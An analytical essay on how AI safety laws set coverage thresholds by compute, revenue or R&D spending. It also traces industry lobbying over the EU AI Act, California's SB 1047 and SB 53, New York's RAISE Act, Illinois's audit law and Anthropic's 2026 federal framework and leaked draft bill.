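A revenue test alone has two serious flaws. It covers a rich company with a weak model, such as a retailer whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries, and it exempts a company that has money but no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised about $3 billion in roughly its first year without selling anything. Such a company could train a very dangerous model and still be exempt.

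A revenue threshold can cover even a successful company too late. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August. If most of that growth came in 2026, a law covering companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would first apply to Moonshot in 2027, after it had published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro.

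### The company as the thing to regulate

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also want coverage under the law to depend on the company, but sparing small companies is not their main reason. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a developer behaves and not from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or use a powerful model internally without telling anyone. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold.

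Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, since developers keep changing and defending their systems after release. American law tends to regulate drugs one product at a time, because what a company does after selling a pill rarely makes it more dangerous. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

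Regulating the company also removes the need to define what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers change their models' weights almost weekly. A developer could report at regular intervals on the dangerous abilities it has found in its systems, and again before any decision likely to increase them sharply.

Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike a revenue threshold, this would cover a rich startup with no customers and exempt a retailer with a modest AI budget. The threshold is also high. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, so $1 billion in total spending could correspond to a final run of about $100 million. The startups that spent $100 million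 on training in their first year could be well below the threshold.

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be easy to spot among so few firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small companies. DeepSeek's training run for V3 would have cost about $6 million at $2 a chip-hour. DeepSeek's research cost much more, but a frugal developer could still build a strong model for far less than $1 billion a year. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate risky systems behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and they still want rules for the largest developers, whose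 systems would pose the newest risks. A spending test is therefore a good way to supervise the leading developers, but it does not protect against a model like K3.1 Pro if its developer spends less than the threshold.

### Four developers, "and" and "or"

Four invented companies show how the tests differ:

- A frontier lab trained its best model with 10^27 operations and earns $20 billion a year.
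- A startup has raised $2 billion and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but has no revenue.
- A small firm earns $15 million a year from legal software. It used 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open model that had taken 4 × 10^25.
- A retailer earns $40 billion a year and trained a customer-service model with 2 × 10^25 operations.

The small firm's situation is common. Cursor, which makes coding software, used one of Moonshot's models to help build its own coding agent, according to Fortune (2026). The table counts only the compute each company used itself.

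| Developer | 10^25 alone | 10^26 alone | $500 million alone | 10^26 **and** $500 million | 10^26 **or** $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup without revenue | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Small fine-tuning firm | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Large retailer | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

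The 10^26 threshold and the revenue threshold each cover two companies, but only the frontier lab meets both. A bill that joins the two tests with "and" would regulate only the lab, while one that uses "or" would also regulate the startup and the retailer.

A rule that covers only companies above both the compute and size thresholds would exempt the startup, although its model used twice the compute of the American threshold and might be as dangerous as one of the lab's. A rule that covers companies above either threshold would make the retailer write safety plans for a chatbot that tracks parcels. If the duties cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.005 percent of the retailer's revenue and 0.1 percent of the money the startup has raised, so the expense would hurt neither much. But regulators would waste time on the retailer, and the startup could lose months if it needed approval before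 release. Covering companies above either threshold is therefore easier to defend for reports and tests than for licensing.

Lawmakers can also use each test for a different purpose, as California does. Under its law, the lab would have all the duties, the startup only the lighter ones, and the other two none. Anthropic's federal proposal also combines tests.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, the law would cover the startup if it spent $1.2 billion on research this year but not if it spent $900 million. The retailer, with perhaps $80 million in AI spending, would be exempt.

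The small firm is exempt under every column, though it would cross the European threshold if the law counted the original model's compute along with the firm's own. The exemption is right for a company that sells legal software. If the firm trained the same open model to break into computers, only an absolute capability threshold would cover it, and only if somebody tested the resulting model. A public institute could test the model if the firm published or sold it, but would have no reason to test one it didn't know about.

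## Lobbying over the EU AI Act and the US state laws

Developers have spent several years lobbying over bills that set thresholds. If incumbents seek strict rules and lawmakers grant them, we would expect the largest developers to have supported the strictest bills and those bills to have passed.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. It regulated AI by use, so a system that ranked job applicants was high-risk and subject to heavy duties, whoever made it. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, because the same model can rank applicants or write a poem. Later drafts proposed treating them as high-risk by default.

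Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that TIME magazine obtained from the European Commission to show that OpenAI lobbied against classifying its general-purpose models as high-risk. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to apply to companies that use AI for a risky purpose, not to the developers of general-purpose models.

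That arrangement would have moved costs onto smaller firms. A startup that used GPT-3 to screen job applications would have had to document and test a system it could not inspect, while OpenAI would have had much lighter obligations. An incumbent can therefore gain from a strict rule without paying to comply with it if the duties fall on its customers.

The European Parliament's version of June 14, 2023 included much of what OpenAI wanted. It did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it left out an amendment on human-like text that the company had opposed. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But this was a negotiating position, not the final law, and because other companies had sought similar changes, the documents don't establish how much OpenAI's own lobbying mattered. They show that OpenAI had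 been trying to loosen European rules months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. The month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark.

Challenger companies led the next campaign. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for foundation models, the term then used for powerful general-purpose models. They wanted codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and a law focused on how AI is used. Mistral, a Paris startup founded that April, was lobbying for the same outcome. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had similar interests.

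In December negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties. The lighter tier covers every general-purpose model, although open-weight developers are excused from much of the paperwork. The heavier tier adds tests for dangerous abilities and applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission said at the time that this threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the heavier duties first fell on American incumbents and not on Mistral. France and Germany had asked for a voluntary system and did not get it, but the threshold initially spared their own companies.

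Two months later Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and some members of the European Parliament asked whether the startup had been serving American interests. The investment was far smaller than the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI, and Mistral had its own obvious reason to oppose the duties, so the deal is weak evidence that Microsoft directed the campaign.

The lobbying then turned to timing, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission let the duties on general-purpose models begin that August as planned. But in November it proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses, which were due to begin in August 2026, and extending some concessions for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed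 to start most of the high-risk duties in December 2027.

The threshold for systemic risk stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $65 billion in revenue is nearly $2 billion, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

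### SB 1047 and its two tests

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It required developers of covered models to write a safety plan before training and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage.

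In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called California's SB 1047 the bare minimum and stressed that it had no licensing regime. That was accurate, but the state attorney general could still have asked a court to step in before a model did any harm.

The cost test made the bill cover fewer models than its compute threshold alone would have. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler estimated, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a training run had to reach about 1.4 × 10^26 before it cost $100 million. By 2026 the price of computing had fallen by almost half, and $100 million would have bought about 2.8 × 10^26. Because the dollar figure was fixed except for inflation adjustments, the amount of compute needed to reach it would have risen as prices fell. This would have eased the problem of a fixed compute threshold covering more small companies every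 year.

A second clause covered companies that modified someone else's model. In the July version, it applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that this would soon catch many startups. As evidence, it said that at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier.

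Google, Meta and apparently OpenAI had trained those three models from scratch. The clause would have covered a startup only if it used that much computation to change a model that was itself above 10^26. The firm's count therefore greatly overstated the number of startups at risk. But the firm was right that the clause had no minimum cost, and legislators added one of $10 million that month. The minimum made no practical difference in 2024, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, but it would have begun to protect companies by about 2027.

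The firm also objected that requiring officers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury would lead startups to hire expensive lawyers. The final text required a signed statement but dropped the perjury clause.

### The open-weight objection

Under the final text, a startup that made small changes to a covered model did not count as its developer and had none of a developer's duties. The original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not create an unreasonable risk. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, written before the final amendments, described this responsibility for modified copies as a more serious problem than paperwork costs, because it would make companies more reluctant to publish weights.

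The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a Meta executive's complaint about SB 1047's "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually disappear.

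Wiener told an audience at the startup accelerator Y Combinator that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Legislators also limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls, so Meta could have published a model and still met that requirement. But they kept the duty of care. Anyone can train the safeguards out of an open model, so a developer could have been confident of meeting that duty only if the model was not very dangerous without them. Supporters would say the bill was meant to have this effect, while opponents thought it would deprive startups of the best free models.

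OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, even though they had good commercial reasons to support it if the objection is correct. They sold access to closed models, and the bill would have put the greatest legal burden on a rival that gave its models away.

### Who supported SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 that frontier safety was a national security matter for the federal government, and that state rules might drive engineers and companies out of California. It endorsed a bill in Congress that would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of SB 1047, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, since the letter did object to state agencies overseeing plans to prevent biological and nuclear attacks, but it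 did not argue that the tests, the audits or the threshold were wrong.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta also sent lawmakers lengthy letters. Among the heads of large developers, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, came closest to plainly endorsing the bill, saying that California should probably pass it.

Anthropic (2024) took a middle position. It had first offered support only if legislators amended the bill, and on August 21 Amodei told Governor Newsom that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. The changes Anthropic had sought mostly made the bill less strict. Legislators had dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and greatly reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic still disliked the state's remaining powers to act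 before harm and a requirement that cloud companies verify their customers.

Critics can point to one sentence in the letter, where Amodei called the compliance burden feasible "for companies like ours". He also wrote that the bill largely exempted smaller companies, and the threshold was not among his remaining complaints. The letter therefore fits his later account that Anthropic wanted startups left alone, but it gives little support to the idea that the company pressed for strict rules. Anthropic's lobbying loosened the rules for every company they covered, including itself.

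Academics were divided too. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech". Li had recently founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Gary Marcus replied that companies able to spend $100 million on training one model are hardly little. He addressed direct costs, but Li also worried that researchers would have fewer open models to work with, which a cost threshold does not solve.

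### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, so he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

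Newsom's argument supports a broader law. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, legislators should find a way to cover the dangerous small ones, and exempting the large ones makes nobody safer. He may have meant that the state needed better evidence before choosing any threshold, since he asked for rules based on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Whatever his reasons, frontier developers had no comparable state duties for another fifteen months, as OpenAI, Meta and Google had wanted.

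Whether this was capture by weak rules depends on the two-part test. Companies lobbied heavily, but so did academics and open-source groups, and the veto message does not show whose arguments influenced the decision. The veto hurt the public only if the bill would have done more good than harm. Anthropic cautiously judged that it would have, which is useful evidence because Anthropic would have had to comply. However, Anthropic published no open-weight models, so it would have borne none of the burden that worried Meta and Li.

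### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, to recommend a better approach. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will become its first chief global affairs officer. Birhane and colleagues counted such moves from public work to industry as a mechanism of capture, but the group finished its report in June 2025, well before the announcement.

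Wiener used the group's work in SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish a report when they release such a model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's audits or its ban on releasing dangerous models, and it does not make developers liable for what other people do with open copies.

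An earlier version of the California bill would have required outside audits starting in 2030. According to an Assembly committee analysis, the delay was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8 and was the only major developer to do so before it passed, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI had urged Newsom in August to let developers comply with federal or European arrangements instead of separate state duties. It had also subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group that supported the bill. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called this intimidation. The company replied that it was investigating whether Encode had ties to Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

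In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei gave two reasons for preferring SB 53 to its predecessor. He thought the precise tests in the 2024 bill would have gone out of date, and he liked SB 53's distinction between large and small companies. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused" of it, he said. As his worry about being accused suggests, an exemption for small companies is also good public relations.

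### Sacks's charge in October 2025

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture. He was responding to an essay that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had just published, which described AI as "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

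Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". A week after the post, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had supported SB 53's $500 million exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that Anthropic had no interest in damaging startups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

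The customer argument is only partly convincing, because a company can sell to most startups and still want a few of them to stop building competing models. The exemption is better evidence, because Anthropic would bear the full set of duties from the first day. Its annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so its 2025 sales were certain to exceed $500 million.

Sacks's claim about responsibility is also hard to support. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the R Street Institute counted 741 AI bills pending in the states in March 2025. They covered subjects such as discrimination, and SB 53 was one bill among hundreds. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate also rejected it, by 99 votes to 1.

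Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made a stronger point in the same dispute when he accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Most leading American developers have their headquarters there, so a California law can set the rules for companies nationwide. His complaint about who gets to decide is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the rules favor incumbents over startups.

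SB 53 may still have given Anthropic a small advantage over some of its largest rivals, since Anthropic has said the law requires what responsible developers already did voluntarily. But writing a safety plan costs little for a company with $500 million in sales, so the advantage could hardly decide a market where training runs cost hundreds of millions.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was much stricter than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The main duties now apply to developers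 with more than $500 million in revenue, the ban on release is gone, and the maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the signed version but continued to ask for a federal law.

The new threshold helps some well-funded companies. A startup that had raised $2 billion and spent $150 million on training, but had no customers, would have had to meet every requirement in the June text but only the lighter ones in the final law. The changes also helped incumbents, whose maximum fines fell by 90 percent. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the June version, but Hochul also had a public reason for the changes, since developers can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones.

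Illinois then went further than either state with SB 315, whose annual outside audits are the first that any state has required. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law uses the same revenue test. The bill passed the House unanimously and drew five votes against it in the Senate, all from Republicans. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments because no national standards existed, according to the nonprofit news service Capitol News Illinois.

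OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had told Wiener in 2024 to leave frontier safety to the federal government. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told an Illinois committee in April 2026 that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states' laws have already established a de facto national standard.

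The audits are the best evidence in these state fights against the idea that incumbents use safety rules to burden startups, because two leading developers accepted a recurring cost from which smaller companies are exempt. But the cost is modest, and at the same time OpenAI was supporting another Illinois bill that was more valuable to it, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harms under certain conditions. The blogger jeanne-s, a critic of the company, cites this bill as part of a pattern in which OpenAI calls for regulation in general but resists specific binding rules. That description fits the company's conduct in 2022 and 2024 well, but by 2026 it was too simple, since OpenAI had backed a binding audit law.

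### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies report their spending on federal lobbying to Congress every quarter. The yearly totals cover every subject they lobby on, not only AI.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | about $26 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | about $3 million |

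Andreessen Horowitz, which also lobbies on cryptocurrency, reported spending more than $1 million on lobbying in 2024. Meta's total is by far the largest because it includes spending on years-old fights over privacy, children's safety and antitrust. The growth in spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is more informative. Each spent about eleven times as much in 2025 as in 2023, and their 2025 totals were nearly equal, although the two companies disagreed about several of the bills described here.

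Campaign spending was much larger. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes what it considers excessive state regulation of AI. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. According to jeanne-s, Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. Meta separately planned to spend about $65 million on state races.

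The donors to Leading the Future fit poorly with the usual account of regulatory capture, in which incumbents want safety rules that would crush startups. They include Andreessen Horowitz, which says it speaks for those startups, and Brockman, the president of OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders were counting on regulation to eliminate Andreessen Horowitz's startups, Brockman would have had no reason to finance the same campaign against regulation. He gave the money personally, and OpenAI supported the Illinois law while he was doing so, but a donation is a stronger signal than a press statement because it costs more.

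Anthropic's $20 million is harder to interpret, since a company would spend that much whether it believed its own warnings or expected strict rules to help it. Its record on particular bills is more informative, because Anthropic repeatedly asked for exemptions for smaller companies and, in 2024, for weaker enforcement against itself.

### Strict bills and light laws

| Measure | Threshold | Positions | Outcome |
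|---|---|---|---|
| EU drafts, 2022 | None; general-purpose models high-risk by default | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google against | Dropped |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 for systemic risk | France, Germany and Mistral against binding rules | Binding duties |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously favorable | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Anthropic for | Law |
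| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $100 million in computing costs | Industry groups against | Rewritten before signing |
| RAISE Act, as signed | 10^26; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Law |
| SB 315, 2026 | 10^26; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | OpenAI and Anthropic for; TechNet against the audits | Law |

Large developers opposed most of the strict measures and endorsed lighter ones. The main exceptions are Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 and Anthropic and OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits. Neither company asked lawmakers to extend those duties to small companies. None of these fights therefore fits the form of capture in which large companies seek strict rules that burden smaller competitors. Altman's 2023 request for licensing fits it better, but no legislature granted the request.

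Capture by weak rules fits more of the record. The best candidates are the European drafts of 2022, the veto of SB 1047 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act, because companies wanted a weaker result each time and got one. But challengers and investors such as Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz, along with open-source groups, fought some of these rules at least as hard as the incumbents did, so the industry as a whole may have captured policy without any one part gaining much over the others. Calling any of these cases capture also requires proof that the stricter rule would have served the public. That is easiest to argue for the RAISE Act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, because the same bill exempted nearly every startup.

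Apart from any effect on startups, a light state law requiring safety plans and incident reports could also help an incumbent by reducing the pressure on legislators to require anything stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want a national rule to replace the state rules. What they would gain depends on whether the national rule is stricter than the laws it overrides.

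## The federal bills of 2026

Any national law would replace some state rules, so what a developer gains from one depends on who has to comply, who can stop a dangerous model, who checks the developer's work, and which state laws no longer apply. Anthropic put its preferences in writing twice in 2026, in a policy framework in June and in a draft bill that leaked in October. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks had suspected an agenda behind the company's warnings since at least May 2025. He accused it of seeking strict rules that only large firms could afford, while safety advocates accused it of seeking weak ones.

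### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 operations to train. The rules would apply only to those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Counting either revenue or spending closes a gap in the state laws. A startup without sales would escape a revenue test but would have to comply once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. A retailer with $40 billion in sales and one customer-service chatbot would stay exempt, because only revenue from AI counts.

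Covered developers would publish a safety framework, certify each year that they had followed it, issue a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted documents, test the most capable models and publish a review. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so they would weigh less on a small firm than the fixed maximum penalties in the state laws.

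Anthropic listed several options for stopping a dangerous model without choosing one. Under these options, an agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed limits on that power, such as making the agency go to court or allowing it to act only on specified violations. One such violation would occur if the developer or its evaluator found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

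The framework would limit preemption more than most industry proposals would. Under it, Congress would leave state law alone unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and even then it would override only state rules on the same functions. The company wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that preemption should be "surgical". The framework also rules out immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's complaint that developers want an approval process to supersede product liability.

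### The October draft

On October 16 Politico published the AEGIS Act, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

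Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

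Anthropic had recent reasons to fear an unchecked executive branch. The Pentagon banned the company in February, and in June the Commerce Department's export controls led it to take its two best models offline for nearly three weeks. But the draft might not have prevented the June controls. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers.

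### Would the 10^25 line catch startups?

In the X post that 24/7 Wall St. quoted, Sacks asked the day after the leak whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the cutoff was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of the leading models. Smaller firms and independent developers would therefore have to pay for safeguards designed for much stronger systems.

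His arithmetic is right and may understate the gap. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025, they now exceed 5 × 10^27 operations, about 500 times the threshold. At 2026 prices, a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $3.6 million, which many startups can afford.

But the June framework doesn't cover every company above that line. A startup that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would pass the compute threshold, but if it earned $30 million a year and spent $80 million on research, it would fall far short of both size thresholds and have no duties under the framework. Without the size test, duties costing $2 million a year would take almost 7 percent of its revenue. Whether Sacks is right about startups therefore depends on whether the October draft kept the size test, which EconoTimes' account of his remarks does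 not mention.

The public descriptions of the draft do not settle whether it kept the framework's size test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the test to the framework, then lists what the bill would require of "covered developers" without defining them. Cimino said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and considered the draft much too weak, said it closely matched the framework. Both comments suggest that Anthropic kept the test. Dropping it would also have reversed the company's public position, since, according to The Decoder, Jack Clark had argued a year earlier that thresholds protecting startups would help the whole industry. But the draft departed from the framework elsewhere, so its scope clause may have changed too.

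Sacks's argument is stronger over the long term. He predicted that the draft would "eventually" sweep in most of Silicon Valley. If the price of computing keeps halving about every two years, a training run of 10^25 operations will cost less than $1 million by 2031. The compute threshold would then exclude few companies that train general-purpose models, so coverage would depend almost entirely on the size test. More software companies will also earn $500 million a year from AI as they build it into their products. These would be large or fast-growing firms, not the seven-person teams that investors describe, but many would be far from the frontier. A threshold that regulators could raise as the frontier moved would answer this objection, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as today's best.

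### The complaint that the draft was too weak

Safety advocates were worried about the companies that the draft clearly did cover. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said he was "viscerally angry" at parts of the bill. He objected that the government would have to prove both that a catastrophe was imminent and that no alternative would prevent it, before a judge who would give it no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer. The bill also appeared to stop states from suspending a model themselves. Calvin concluded that people would be less protected than under existing law.

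The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California law, as Cimino pointed out. They help define the risks for which a large developer there must write a plan, but Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when a judge could stop a model, making them a barrier to government action. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. The draft did not require the harm to have happened already, but an official would have to persuade a judge with a prediction, which is difficult for a kind of accident that has no precedent.

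Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than anything other frontier developers had proposed. It also improved on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, by having auditors work continuously and giving them better access to information. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules. He acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still limit those two powers, because they would be the easiest for a president who disliked a particular company to abuse.

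Bullock's concession makes it hard to classify the draft as an attempt at capture by weak rules. Under the two-part test, critics would have to show that a broader power to block models would serve the public, and that depends on who holds it. After June 2026, a developer could reasonably fear a Commerce secretary acting on unpublished evidence. The critics have a stronger case when they compare the draft with Anthropic's own June framework. The court clause was consistent with that framework, which listed going through a court as an option, but the preemption clause was not. Bores pointed out that Anthropic had opposed overriding state law without a federal regime at least as strong as its June proposal, and then circulated a weaker bill that overrode state law.

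Cimino conceded some of this in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted and disputed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, and that the power to halt a model must not be so hard to use that nobody uses it when it is needed. He still defended the principle that a court should decide.

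Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward, because some AI failures may be irreversible. He said the draft made one large improvement over earlier proposals by letting a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its public release.

### Paying and choosing the evaluator

Critics of the draft often mention that developers could pay their evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay their auditors. Both require that the fee not depend on the findings. That condition removes the crudest incentive but not the subtler one Bullock described, in which evaluators compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

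Suppose a strict evaluator has a 20 percent chance of finding a problem that would delay a product and cost the developer $100 million, while a lenient one has a 5 percent chance. The expected cost of delay is $20 million with the strict evaluator and $5 million with the lenient one, so a developer that cared only about money would pay up to $15 million more for the lenient one. Because the developer chooses its evaluator, this incentive exists even when the fee is fixed.

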